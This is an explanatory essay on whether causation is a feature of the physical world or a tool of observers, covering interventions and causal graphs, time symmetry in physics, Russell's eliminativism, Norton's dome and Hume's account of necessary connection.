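# Is Causation a Feature of the Physical World or a Tool of the Observer?

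## What it means to ask whether causation is in the world

Causation is the relation in which one thing brings about another or makes a difference to it. Sparks cause fires, smoking causes lung cancer, and the Moon's gravity causes the tides. The relation runs one way, so the fire does not cause the spark, and in every familiar case the cause comes before the effect. Doctors, engineers, courts and experimenters all depend on it. Yet physicists write their basic laws as equations that link the state of a system at one time to its states at other times. These equations contain no term for "cause" and mostly do not distinguish the past from the future. For more than a century, philosophers and physicists have disagreed about whether causation belongs to the physical world or comes from the observers and agents who describe it.

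### A barometer and a storm

When air pressure drops, the needle of a barometer falls, and a storm often follows. The needle gives good warning of the storm, but nobody thinks it causes the storm. Papineau (1978) put this intuition in terms of what would have happened otherwise. Rain would still have followed the drop in pressure if the barometer had not fallen, but not if no water vapour had condensed.

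Some invented figures make the point exact. Suppose that a weather station keeps records for 1,000 days.

| Air pressure | Needle | Days | Days with a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 180 | 126 |
| Low | Normal | 20 | 14 |
| Normal | Low | 40 | 2 |
| Normal | Normal | 760 | 38 |

The needle reads low on 220 days, and storms follow on 128 of them (58%). It reads normal on 780 days, and storms follow on 52 of them (about 7%). The needle's reading is therefore correlated with storms, meaning that information about one changes the probability of the other. A sailor who can see only the needle has good reason to use it to predict storms.

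Now suppose someone opens the instrument every morning, tosses a coin, and pins the needle at "low" or "normal" according to the toss. This doesn't affect the weather, so storms will still come on about 18% of days, whether the needle is pinned at "low" or "normal", and the needle will no longer correlate with storms. If the same person could somehow set the air pressure by coin toss instead, storms would come on 70% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others.

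The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this contrast. P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that someone *observes* a low reading, here 0.58. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability given that someone *sets* the reading to low, here 0.18. Pearl uses the second kind of probability to define the causal effect of one variable on another.

The table also shows where the correlation came from. On days of low pressure, storms follow a low needle 126 times in 180 and a normal needle 14 times in 20, which is 70% in both cases. Once the pressure is known, the needle adds nothing. Philosophers say that a factor C *screens off* A from B when A and B are correlated but become independent given C:

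P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

If A is a low needle, B is a storm and C is low pressure, the left side is 126/200, or 0.63, and the right side is 0.9 × 0.7, also 0.63. Without the condition on pressure, the equality fails, because a low needle and a storm occur together on 12.8% of days, compared with about 4% if they were independent. The philosopher of physics Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1956 that such correlations generally have a common cause in the past that screens off the two events from each other.

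Screening off is evidence of a common cause, not proof. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, calls it a fallible indicator, and the table shows why. Its numbers are consistent with pressure driving both the needle and the storm. They are equally consistent with a stranger explanation, that the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the storm, because the middle link in a causal chain also screens off the two ends from each other. No number of further records from undisturbed days could distinguish the two explanations, but pinning the needle would.

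### Graphs, equations and interventions

Researchers who study causal inference draw such stories as *causal graphs*. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. The ordinary story about the weather has this graph:

needle ← pressure → storm

A *structural causal model* adds an equation for every variable, of the form x = f(parents, u). The "parents" are the variables with arrows into x, and u is a disturbance that stands for everything the model leaves out. The disturbances must be statistically independent of each other. The storm's u might stand for humidity and wind, and the needle's for a sticky spring. To reproduce the table, let each u be a random number between 0 and 1. When pressure is low, a storm occurs if its u is below 0.7, and the needle reads low if its own u is below 0.9. When pressure is normal, both thresholds are 0.05.

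Structural equations have a direction that ordinary algebraic equations lack. In algebra, rearranging y = 2x into x = y/2 doesn't change its content. In a structural equation, the left side depends on the right, so rearranging it changes what it implies would happen if someone changed y.

An *intervention* changes one variable from outside the system and cuts that variable off from its usual causes. In Pearl's treatment, we intervene on the needle by replacing its equation with "needle = low" and leaving every other equation unchanged. This removes the arrow from pressure to needle on the graph. The needle does not appear in the storm's equation, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.18.

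A deliberate act may not count as an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer's dial to match it. The reading still predicts storms, even though a person sets it. A drug trial can go wrong in a different way. If patients recover because swallowing a pill raises their hopes, giving them the pill affects recovery by a route other than the drug. The philosopher James Woodward therefore sets four conditions. The intervention must take complete control of the variable, and it must not influence the supposed effect except through that variable. It must not itself result from something that influences the effect independently, and it must leave the other causes of the effect as they were. A coin toss meets these conditions fairly well, which is why experimenters randomise.

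This definition does not mention people. A natural process can meet all four conditions, and scientists speak of a "natural experiment" when one does. On this account, a causal claim can be true of a world that never contained a human being. But every condition uses the word "cause" or an equivalent. An investigator who already knows some other causal facts can use the definition to find out whether pressure causes storms, but it cannot reduce causal facts to non-causal ones, so it leaves open what causation consists in and whether physics can accommodate it.

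### Laws without a direction

A collision between two equal balls on a frictionless table shows the difficulty that physics raises. Ball A rolls east at three metres per second and strikes ball B, which is at rest. A stops, and B rolls off eastwards at three metres per second. In a film of the collision run backwards, B rolls in from the east, strikes A and stops, and A rolls off to the west. Newton's laws allow both processes. A law is *time-reversal invariant* if, for every process it allows, it also allows the process run backwards.

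The equations don't favour the description most people would give, that A's arrival caused B's departure. A physicist can use them to calculate the speeds after the collision from the speeds before it, or the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*, Newton's laws equally support the claims that if the balls had started differently they would have ended differently, and that if they had ended differently they must have started differently. The physicist Carlo Rovelli (2022), in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, asks what two colliding stones would have done without the collision. The laws allow them either to have kept their earlier velocities throughout or to have had their later velocities all along.

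The symmetry has a known exception, whose meaning is disputed. Experiments on certain particles, together with a general theorem of quantum theory, imply that some laws are invariant only if one simultaneously reverses time, swaps left with right and exchanges positive with negative charge. The philosopher Tim Maudlin concludes that the fundamental laws are not time-reversal invariant. Rovelli objects that people choose by convention which charge to call positive and which side to call left, so nothing measurable distinguishes one direction of time from the other. Whoever is right, the effect plays no part in billiards or the weather, where people easily tell causes from effects, so it is unlikely to be the source of the direction of ordinary causation.

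Many everyday processes have a direction. Cream poured into coffee spreads until the cup is an even brown, and nobody has seen it separate again. The laws governing the molecules permit the reverse, so they can't explain the direction by themselves. The usual explanation relies on counting the possible arrangements of the molecules, because in far more of them the cream is mixed than separate.

The cream can be modelled as 100 droplets, each in either the upper or the lower half of the cup. The exact state of every particle is a *microstate*. A description by large-scale quantities, such as "all the cream is on top" or "the cream is evenly spread", is a *macrostate*. Only one arrangement puts all 100 droplets on top, while about 10²⁹ arrangements put 50 in each half. The *entropy* of a macrostate measures how many microstates realise it; in the definition that goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann,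 it is proportional to the logarithm of that number. As the droplets move around, they will almost certainly leave the single unmixed arrangement and end up in one of the far more numerous mixed or nearly mixed ones, so entropy rises.

The argument works only if one describes the cup by macrostates and ignores differences between the microstates that realise them, which physicists call *coarse-graining*. If one followed each droplet individually, each arrangement would be just one among many, and "mixed" would not be a privileged category. Rovelli concludes that in a purely mechanical description of the colliding stones, without coarse-graining, there is no entropy and no intrinsic difference between past and future.

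The same counting argument, applied to the past, would suggest that the cream was probably mixed an hour ago too. To get the right answer, one has to add that the cream started on top. For the universe as a whole, many physicists add the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the early universe had very low entropy.

The difference between past and future may be a fact about the world, not something we create, even if it appears only under coarse-graining. A person decides to divide the cup into an upper and a lower half, but the number of arrangements on each side of the line is then a matter of fact. Something similar may be true of causal claims. Ismael argues in *Causation in a Physical World* that whether one variable causes another depends on which variables a model includes, and that context and purpose guide this choice. Once the choice is made, she holds, whether the causal relation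 exists is a factual question.

### Fundamental, mind-independent, useful

The question "Is causation real?" tends to combine three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether causation is *fundamental*, meaning one of the world's basic ingredients. The second is whether it is *mind-independent*, meaning that it holds whether or not any observer or agent exists or thinks about it. The third is whether the concept is *useful*.

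Temperature is mind-independent but not fundamental. A single molecule has no temperature, and the temperature of a gas depends on the average energy of motion of very many molecules. Yet stars were hot long before anything existed that could feel or measure heat. The constellation Orion is useful, since sailors have steered by it, but it depends on an observer. Its stars lie at very different distances and form the figure of a hunter only for someone looking from our part of the galaxy who is inclined to see one. And a fundamental property of some particle might be of no use to anyone.

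So the absence of causes from the equations of fundamental physics does not by itself show that causation is unreal or that people invented it. Rovelli, who thinks that causation has no place at the elementary level, compares it in this respect to the concept "cat". Doctors need to distinguish smoking, which causes lung cancer, from going into hospital, which is correlated with death from lung cancer but does not cause it. That need is a good reason to keep the concept of causation, but it does not settle what in the world, if anything, the concept fundamentally refers to.

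People treat the questions as one partly because the ordinary idea of causation already combines their subjects. Kistler, following the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, lists ten central connotations of the idea. These include that causes raise the chance of their effects, that they do not come after them, and that if a causes b then b does not cause a. The list also includes objectivity (whether a causes b does not depend on us) and the idea that one can use a cause as a means to its effect. A theory that explains very well how causes serve as means may have trouble explaining objectivity.

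Woodward has proposed a related division, between projects rather than questions. The aim of a *metaphysical* project is to find whatever makes causal claims true. Its main parties are Humeans, named after David Hume, who hold that the world is at bottom a pattern of local facts without necessary connections, and non-Humeans, who add something that governs or produces the pattern, such as powers or necessitating laws. The aim of a *descriptive* project is to describe how people in fact reason about causes or what they mean by the word. Philosophers doing this have mostly tested definitions against their own judgements about brief stories, often involving two children called Billy and Suzy who throw rocks. The aim of a *functional* project is to work out what causal thinking is for and how well it serves that purpose, and the results may include recommended improvements. Nancy Cartwright's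 argument that people need causal knowledge to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones belongs here, as does the example of the pinned needle.

Woodward (2014), in *A Functional Account of Causation*, argues for understanding causal reasoning through its goals and purposes rather than through metaphysics or the reconstruction of intuitions. The division between these projects is helpful even to readers who don't share that preference. If psychologists established that everybody pictures causes as pushes, they would have discovered something about human thinking, but physics might still contain nothing that corresponds to a push. Similarly, a concept of cause that proved useless in cosmology could still be indispensable in a hospital. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the fit between causation and physics as a separate problem within each project. The fit matters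 most in metaphysics, since any account of what makes causal claims true has to be compatible with the physics we accept.

### "Causality" in relativity

Physicists also use "causality" for a rule that has no direction. *Relativistic causality* is the rule that no influence travels faster than light. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so if a flash on Earth and a tremor on the Moon occur half a second apart, neither can influence the other, whichever comes first. The corresponding condition in quantum field theory is also symmetrical. It requires that quantities belonging to two regions too far apart for light to pass between them commute, meaning that multiplying them in either order gives the same result.

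If the tremor comes three seconds after the flash, the rule permits a connection between them, but it does not imply that there is one or specify which event would be the cause. The barometer and the storm also satisfy the rule, though neither causes the other. Rovelli therefore treats it as a necessary condition for directed causation, and one much weaker than causation itself. The physicist Fritz Rohrlich found three meanings of "causality" in classical physics alone: predictability, the limit on the speed of signals, and the absence of "advanced" effects, in which a field would respond before its source had acted. Only the last concerns the difference between cause and effect. A physicist who says that a theory "respects causality" may mean only that nothing in it travels faster than light, which is not evidence that the theory contains causes.

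### Five positions

Eliminativists hold, as Bertrand Russell did in 1912, that nothing in the world corresponds to the notion of cause and that science should drop it. Projectivists hold that when we call something a cause, we treat a habit or standpoint of our own as a feature of the world. Perspectivalists, such as the philosopher Huw Price, hold that causal claims are true relative to the standpoint of an agent who deliberates and acts. Fundamentalists think causal relations or powers are among the basic ingredients of the world. Non-fundamentalists think causal facts are real but depend on non-causal facts, as facts about temperature depend on facts about molecules.

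The boundaries between these positions are not perfectly sharp. A perspectivalist can agree with a non-fundamentalist that causation is absent from the basic laws, but disagree about whether an account of causation must include an agent's standpoint. Even an eliminativist may allow that talk of causes is harmless in everyday life.

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. PhilPapers' *Causation* gives 892 respondents' answers to the question about causation. About 37% accepted or leaned towards a counterfactual or difference-making view, on which, roughly, the effect would have been different without the cause. About 23% favoured a view of causation as a process or as production, and 21% took it to be primitive, meaning that it can't be analysed into anything else. Only 4% said that causation does not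 exist, and 12% were undecided. The shares overlap because some respondents chose more than one option.

These figures show that eliminativism is a small minority view in the profession. They are much less informative about the other four positions, because the survey had no question about whether causation depends on observers. The answer "primitive" comes close to fundamentalism. A philosopher who chose "difference-making" could be a non-fundamentalist who thinks that pressure would make a difference to storms on a planet without life, or a perspectivalist who thinks that the notion of making a difference has no meaning apart from creatures who might act.

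## The view that physics has no causes

Modern eliminativism goes back to *On the Notion of Cause* (Russell 1913), a paper that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the Aristotelian Society in its 1912–13 session. Russell argued that physicists had stopped looking for causes because there are none. He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and said it survives, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm. He also observed that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy.

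The absence of the word "cause" from physics proves little by itself. The philosopher of physics John Norton compares it to a report of a bank robbery that describes the picking of the lock and the bagging of the cash but never uses the word "theft" (Norton 2003, *Causation as Folk Science*). Russell had to show that nothing in physics plays the role of a cause under another name, and he tries to do this in much of his paper. Norton also argues that causes are not hidden in physics in this way.

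### A penny and an earthquake

Russell attacked a principle that philosophers of his day worded in various ways. Its precise form is that for any event there is a second event and a time interval such that, whenever the first occurs, the second follows after that interval. For example, someone puts a penny in a ticket machine, and a few seconds later a ticket comes out.

Many philosophers had assumed that a cause is immediately next to its effect in time. Russell replied that no two instants are next to each other, because there is always another between them. A cause immediately next to its effect would therefore have to last for a while. If it changed during that time, only its later part would be next to the effect, and the earlier part could have been different without altering the effect. The same reasoning applies to the later part, so the cause could be shortened without limit. If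 the cause did not change, it would suddenly turn into its effect at a moment no different from any before it. Russell found this too strange to accept and concluded that there must be a gap in time between cause and effect.

But an earthquake may overturn the machine in the gap between the penny going in and the ticket coming out, so the penny does not guarantee the ticket. To guarantee it, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and of everything else that might interfere. Yet a law about what happens "whenever" an event occurs is informative only if the event can occur again. That is why we say "putting in a penny" and don't specify the penny's temperature. Each addition to the cause makes it less likely to recur, and a cause that includes the whole environment will almost certainly never recur. The principle "same cause, same effect" is therefore reliable only when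 the cause is described so completely that the principle is useless.

Russell accepted that everyday life contains many dependable sequences, such as a stone hitting a window and the window breaking, and that a few may never fail. In such cases, he thought, the two events happen to form a "practically isolated" system, meaning that other things in the universe could have prevented the second event but didn't. But he denied that science aims to discover such sequences. "Bodies fall" is an early and vague result. How fast they fall depends on their shape and the density of the air. Even in a vacuum, it depends on latitude and altitude and, in theory, on the positions of the Sun and Moon. As a science improves, the list of relevant antecedents grows.

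This is a strong argument against the idea that a cause guarantees its effect. Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, replies that we should drop that idea but keep the notion of cause. Suppose that Slim shoots Bruce. The shot did not guarantee Bruce's death, since Slim might have missed, but it may still be true that Bruce would have lived if Slim had not fired. A guarantee has to hold whatever else happens, which is why Russell had to keep enlarging the cause. By contrast, "if Slim had not fired, Bruce would have lived" can be true even though "if Slim had not fired and Sharon had, Bruce would have lived" is false. On this account, the penny caused the ticket if there would have been no ticket without it, and the possibility of an earthquake doesn't matter.

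### Arsenic, and equations in place of causes

A cause also seems to determine its effect, but not the other way around. A dose of arsenic leads to death, but a death could have had many different causes. Russell thought this asymmetry arises because we describe the cause precisely and the effect vaguely. If we describe the effect as the whole state of the world five minutes later, the same dose of arsenic is compatible with countless different effects, and the asymmetry is reversed.

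Eagle objects that causation may relate local events rather than states of the whole world. Even if each total state fixes every other, one type of local event might always lead to a second type that can also come about in other ways. The relation between the two would then be asymmetric. But Eagle recognises that the earthquake argument applies here too, because hardly any local event guarantees another.

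Russell replaced causes with differential equations. If we know the positions of a set of gravitating bodies at two instants, we can in principle calculate their positions at any other time. Suppose a stone thrown straight up leaves the ground at time zero and lands two seconds later. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second per second, it must have been 5 metres up after one second. This hardly resembles a cause followed by an effect, because one of the two facts used in the calculation is later than the result. In Russell's view, the constant element in science is the equation, not any repeated sequence of events, and the future "determines" the past in exactly the sense in which the past determines the future, namely that one quantity is a function of others. He thought the belief that causes also "compel" their effects or "operate" came from an analogy with the human will.

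Two physicists had already made similar complaints. Gustav Kirchhoff wrote in 1876 that the notion of cause was vague, and Ernst Mach wanted to replace it with the mathematical concept of a function. The philosopher John Earman makes a modern version of the complaint, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two colliding billiard balls. Most people would say that hitting one ball with a hammer at the moment of collision would change its later motion. But Newton's equations are equally compatible with a change in its earlier motion instead. Earman thinks disputes about such questions are contests between intuitions.

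Structural causal models largely overcome the objection that causation is vague, since their equations are exact and they define what it means to set a variable. They don't overcome Earman's objection, because the person who builds the model determines the direction of causation by choosing which variable to put on the left of each equation.

### Ninety million kilometres of causes

The philosopher Hartry Field adapted the argument about complete causes to relativity. The *backward light cone* of an event contains every place and time from which a signal could reach it without travelling faster than light. In a deterministic relativistic theory, only the complete state of a cross-section of this cone determines the event. Light travels about 90 million kilometres in five minutes, so deriving the arsenic victim's exact condition five minutes after the dose would require the state of everything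 within that distance at the time of the dose. That is more than halfway to the Sun. Newtonian physics has no limit on speed, so the derivation would require the state of the entire universe.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this leaves a defender of causation with three uncomfortable options. They can treat the state of the whole region as a single cause, so that causes are no longer local. They can count everything in the region as a cause, including every pebble on the Moon. Or they can single out the arsenic for reasons outside physics, such as an interest in blame or prevention.

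In *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, Linford (2025) uses an example about the brain to show what is wrong with counting everything as a cause. Suppose one circuit in a person's brain realises an intention to act, another realises an intention not to act, and the person acts. At the level of particles, both circuits belong to the state that fixes the action, and neither has priority. But nobody would explain the action by the intention not to act. Linford concludes that we can identify the right cause only in a coarse-grained description.

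A common reply is that physics describes an enormous web of causes, from which we pick out the few that interest us. This explains why someone investigating a fire mentions the short circuit but not the oxygen, though both are causes. It works less well for the lunar pebble, whose gravity makes a minute difference to the exact positions of the victim's molecules but almost certainly none to whether the victim is dead. To separate the pebble from the poison, we have to ask about the death rather than the exact microstate. Field's argument is therefore strongest against causation between exact states, and much weaker against causation between the large-scale events that people usually call causes and effects.

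### The argument from time symmetry

The most influential argument against causes in physics concerns direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in six steps, which amount to this:

1. Causal relations have a direction in time.
2. The laws of our well-established physical theories have the same character towards the past as towards the future.
3. Laws with the same character in both directions cannot be the basis of a relation that has a direction in time.
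4. So the laws of physics are not the basis of causal relations.
5. Anything that does not have its basis in the laws has no legitimate role in physics.
6. So causal relations have no legitimate role in physics.

One objection to step 5 is that physics includes more than laws. Physicists also make general assumptions about how processes start, such as that the early universe had low entropy, and the direction of causation might come from those. The philosopher Alyssa Ney instead rejects step 1 and proposes a scientific notion of causation in which causation runs both ways. Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age*, regard her disagreement with Russell's followers as verbal, because both sides accept that the laws relate states symmetrically and differ only over whether to call that relation "causation".

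Farr and Reutlinger's main point is that "the same character" in step 2 can mean either that the laws are time-reversal invariant or that the laws, together with the state of a system at one time, determine its earlier and later states. They describe a theory with the second property but not the first. Its only law is that some quantity grows by one unit every second. If the quantity is 2 now, it was 1 a second ago and will be 3 a second from now, so its present value determines its past and future values. But the reversed process, in which the quantity shrinks, violates the law.

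Rovelli mentions a rule that lets us work out earlier states from later ones, even though the reversed sequence of states breaks the rule. A system has two quantities, A and B. At each step, A stays the same and A + B replaces B, so the state (2, 3) becomes (2, 5). Subtracting A from the new B recovers (2, 3), so each state determines the other. The reversed sequence would go from (2, 5) to (2, 3), but the rule turns (2, 5) into (2, 7).

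Dependence under the rule is also asymmetrical. If A starts at 4 instead of 2 and B still starts at 3, the final sum is 7 instead of 5. But if the final sum is 7 and the other final quantity is still 2, the initial state must have been (2, 5), so A still started at 2. The final sum thus depends on the initial value of A, but not vice versa. Two complete states can determine each other even though the dependence between particular quantities in them is one-way.

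Rovelli says that this does not happen in classical or quantum mechanics, because the rule is not time-reversal invariant. That seems too quick. If A is the velocity of a freely drifting body and B is its position, the rule describes the body's motion over one second. Physicists normally reverse velocities when they reverse a motion, and the resulting sequence, from (−2, 5) to (−2, 3), obeys the rule. So this kind of asymmetry occurs even in the simplest Newtonian motion. It can't give causation a direction, however, because there is a matching asymmetry in the opposite direction. The final velocity makes a difference to the initial position, but the initial position makes no difference to the final velocity.

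Farr and Reutlinger argue that time-reversal invariance does not exclude causes. A reversed film of a collision shows the balls moving in the opposite directions from the original, so it shows different states. Someone who believes that earlier states produce later ones, as Maudlin does, can say that ball A's arrival produces ball B's departure in the original process and that B's arrival produces A's departure in the reversed one. These claims would conflict only if the two films described the same process, which would need a separate argument.

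Determination in both directions is a greater problem for causes, because it concerns a single pair of states. If the laws relate two states only by mutual dependence, that relation cannot be the one-way relation of cause to effect. Farr and Reutlinger think this is also what Russell had in mind when he wrote that the future determines the past.

Even this version shows only that the laws are not causal. To conclude that causation is not fundamental, Farr and Reutlinger also need the premise that we may accept causal facts as fundamental only if the fundamental laws explicitly state them. They don't defend it at length, but they cite an argument by Huw Price and Brad Weslake that causal facts beyond physics would be impossible to know about and practically irrelevant. Maudlin would reject the premise, since his belief in production rests largely on the experience of passing time. Even with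 the premise, the argument allows for causes at higher levels, such as those in medicine, so it supports non-fundamentalism at least as well as eliminativism.

This distinction seems to weaken Maudlin's reply from particle physics, which rests on an effect called CP violation. Rovelli objects that the labels for charge and side are conventional. He also compares the reply to the mistake of thinking that Maxwell's equations have a preferred direction in time because reversing a solution requires changing the sign of a field. Whether or not that comparison is fair, a law that is not time-reversal invariant can still determine the past as well as the future, as the law for the steadily growing quantity does.

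Chance is a more serious difficulty for the argument. The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in 1965 that a genuinely probabilistic theory cannot have non-trivial probabilistic laws in both directions of time, giving the probabilities of later states from earlier ones and of earlier states from later ones. Farr and Reutlinger name versions of quantum mechanics in which the quantum state randomly "collapses" as the leading candidates for fundamental laws that work in only one direction of time. Step 2 therefore depends on the interpretation of quantum mechanics, about which physicists disagree.

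### Does causation restrict anything?

Norton poses a dilemma. Either requiring a science to conform to cause and effect restricts what it can say about the facts, or it doesn't. If it does, somebody should be able to state a restriction that holds in every science, and Norton thinks all such attempts have failed. Aristotle's "final causes", the goals towards which processes move, lost their place in the seventeenth century. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another at a distance through a vacuum, but by the nineteenth century physicists had reluctantly accepted that gravity acts this way. Determinism fails in standard quantum theory, where a radium-221 atom has a one-in-two chance of decaying within 30 seconds and no further information would settle whether it will. Quantum correlations between distant particles also make it hard to insist that causes act locally.

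If the requirement restricts nothing, calling a process "causal" adds no factual content, and Norton describes the word as "an empty honorific". He contrasts causes, which have no common measure, with energy. Heat, motion and electricity all involve energy, which physicists measure in joules and can convert from one form to another.

One could weaken the restriction and require only that causes give their effects definite probabilities. Norton has a counterexample to this from Newtonian physics. A small mass rests on top of a frictionless dome. The dome's surface drops away from the top by a height h = (2/3g)r^(3/2), where r is the distance from the top measured along the surface and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, the force pulling a unit mass outwards is √r, so Newton's second law gives

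r″ = √r

where r″ is the acceleration. One solution is r = 0 at all times, so that the mass stays where it is. But there are others. For any time T, the mass can remain at the top until T and then slide off in any direction, following

r = (t − T)⁴/144

Six units of time after T, for example, r is 1296/144, or 9. The acceleration, (t − T)²/12, is 36/12, or 3. This is the square root of r, so the motion satisfies the law.

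Nothing happens at T to set the mass moving. T is the last moment of rest, and there is no first moment of motion at which to look for a cause. Newton's laws also give no probabilities for different values of T. If the mass were equally likely to start moving in any of infinitely many seconds, the probability for each second would be zero, and the mass would never move. One could assume an average waiting time, as with the decay of a radioactive atom, but nothing in the physical description determines what that time would be.

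The example is less strange when run backwards. Someone slides a mass up the dome at exactly the right speed for it to stop at the top and stay there. In reverse, the mass rests at the top and then slides off. The dome's shape allows the mass to reach the top in a finite time, whereas on a hemisphere a mass with exactly the right speed would take forever.

The standard objection is that the force violates the *Lipschitz condition*, which requires the difference in force between two nearby points to be no more than some fixed multiple of the distance between them. On the dome, the force at a distance of 0.01 from the top is 0.1, which is ten times the distance. At 0.0001 it is 0.01, a hundred times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit towards the top. When the condition holds, the starting position and velocity determine a unique motion. The philosopher Samuel Fletcher therefore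 argues that whether Newtonian physics is deterministic depends on whether one includes such conditions in the theory.

Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, responds that the condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, so making it a law might also exclude harmless systems. He says that he has seen no satisfactory "fourth law" that would remove the dome, and that for most of the theory's history physicists took Newton's three laws to define it. He accepts that no such dome could exist, because quantum mechanics does not allow a mass to be exactly at rest at an exact point, and any give in the surface would spoil its shape. But his claim is only about what Newton's theory implies.

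The dome therefore shows only that Newton's three laws do not imply that every change of motion has a cause. It does not show that uncaused motions occur, and it is no evidence against the claim that the arsenic killed someone.

Woodward offers a different way out of the dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with his functional project. A concept can be useful in some areas and have no application in others, and causal reasoning may be like this even within physics. Norton, by contrast, assumes that a restriction must apply to every science to count at all. Woodward's reply succeeds if the question is whether the concept of causation is worth having, but it does not defend the view Norton set out to refute, that a causal principle governs everything in nature.

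Norton does not want to abolish causes. He compares them to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was made of. Heat spreading along a metal bar behaves like a fluid whose total quantity never changes, as long as none of it turns into work. He thinks that in suitable conditions the world likewise behaves as if it contained causes.

### Eliminativism after Russell

Few philosophers now go as far as Russell did in 1912, and Russell himself later moved away from that position. Frisch and Blanchard (2020), in *Notes to Causation in Physics*, point out that by 1927 he was writing that "all science rests upon induction and causality". Linford calls the usual position today "Neo-Russellianism". It holds that causation is not physically fundamental, but that causal relations are real and help people choose effective strategies. The second claim reflects Nancy Cartwright's well-known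 reply to Russell.

Linford lists four arguments for this position. The first three are those from two-way determination, whole light cones and indeterminism. The fourth comes from Thomas Kuhn and Michael Redhead, who held that modern physics treats all motion as natural motion, which needs no external cause. In general relativity, for example, a falling stone follows the curvature of spacetime. The arguments are not all compatible, because an indeterministic theory of quantum collapse supports the third but conflicts with the first.

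Some physicists remain closer to the original view. In *Causality in Physics*, De Angelis (2024) traces how physicists from Galileo onwards made progress without defining "cause". For instance, Lagrange and Hamilton reformulated mechanics in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries so that physicists could derive a body's path from a condition on the whole path, without starting from forces. However, De Angelis does not recommend dropping causation and suggests that it emerges at large scales.

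Anselmi (2026), in *On Causality and Predictivity*, recommends dropping causation from fundamental physics. He works on a theory of quantum gravity that gives up the order of cause and effect over extremely short times, and he argues that this is no great loss. One of his examples is an oscillating electric charge, whose motion is compatible both with waves that spread outwards from it and with waves that converge on it. Conditions far away determine which occur, so he argues that the oscillation alone is not the cause of the outgoing wave. He also gives a relativistic version of the earthquake example. An object whose light has not yet reached us may arrive in time to upset any prediction, so we can never be certain that a present state of affairs will have its expected result.

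Anselmi's central argument is about acting on a system from outside. He considers an equation in which a particle's acceleration depends on the force that will act on it slightly later. If an experimenter applies the force, the equation seems to violate causality, because predicting the motion requires knowing what the experimenter will do next. If the force comes from a spring, this apparent violation disappears, because the particle's position and velocity at one time determine its whole motion. Anselmi infers that talk of causes makes sense only when something external acts on a system. But whatever is external to one system is part of a larger one, and nothing is external to the universe. A true cause would have to act on nature without being part of it, so he concludes that there are none.

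The first step is close to the definition of an intervention as a change from outside the system. The last step requires whatever acts from outside to be exempt from the laws of nature, which is a much stronger condition. The coin toss that decides where to pin the barometer's needle obeys the laws of mechanics, and to count as an intervention it only needs to be independent of the weather's other causes. Similarly, Rovelli counts a meteorite as an intervention on the surface of the Moon, since someone studying the surface can ignore how the meteorite came to be on its path. Anselmi's argument is more persuasive about the universe as a whole, because nothing could intervene on it. If causal claims are about the results of interventions, it is unclear what it would mean for one total state of the universe to cause the next.

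## The view that the mind supplies the causal link

Russell suspected that people believe causes "compel" their effects because they imagine causes acting as the human will does. The Scottish philosopher David Hume had considered and rejected that explanation more than 160 years earlier. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he traced the idea of a causal tie to a habit of expectation. Immanuel Kant agreed that the idea comes from the mind, but argued that we could not experience events without it.

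### Hume and the billiard balls

Hume held that all our ideas are copies of "impressions", his word for sensations and feelings. He thought that to find out what an obscure idea contains, we should look for the impression it copies. He wanted to clarify the idea of a necessary connection, the tie that supposedly makes an effect follow from its cause.

When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees the first ball arrive and the second move off, but sees no tie between the two events. Hume argued that if the first ball's power were visible, someone who had never seen a collision could predict the result just by looking at the ball, which nobody can do.

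The will doesn't give us the idea either. We want to raise an arm and the arm goes up, but we don't perceive how the wish moves it. We know only from experience that we can move our fingers but not our liver. Someone whose arm has just become paralysed often tries to move it and feels as much power over it as a healthy person does. Hume also pointed out that the will acts first on nerves and muscles, which a person moving an arm is unaware of.

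After watching one ball strike another many times, people say that the impact makes the second ball move. The hundredth collision looks just like the first, so the idea that the impact makes the ball move can't come from anything in the balls. The observer has changed, and now expects the second ball to move as soon as the first one strikes it. Hume concluded that this felt transition from one thought to the next is the impression from which we copy the idea of necessary connection.

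Hume then gave two definitions of a cause. On the regularity definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. On the mental definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where the appearance of the first always makes us think of the second. Something can meet one definition without meeting the other. If frost always cracks a certain kind of rock on a planet that nobody has observed, the regularity exists, but nobody sees the frost and thinks of the rock cracking. A gambler who has won twice in a red scarf may think of winning whenever he puts it on, although wearing it is not regularly followed by winning.

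Both definitions would wrongly count the falling needle of a perfect barometer as the cause of a storm. The needle would fall before every storm and at no other time, which satisfies the regularity definition, and its fall would make an experienced sailor think of a storm, which satisfies the mental one. Hume restated the regularity definition, "in other words", as the claim that without the first object the second would never have existed. But this is a different claim, because storms would still come if someone pinned the needle in place.

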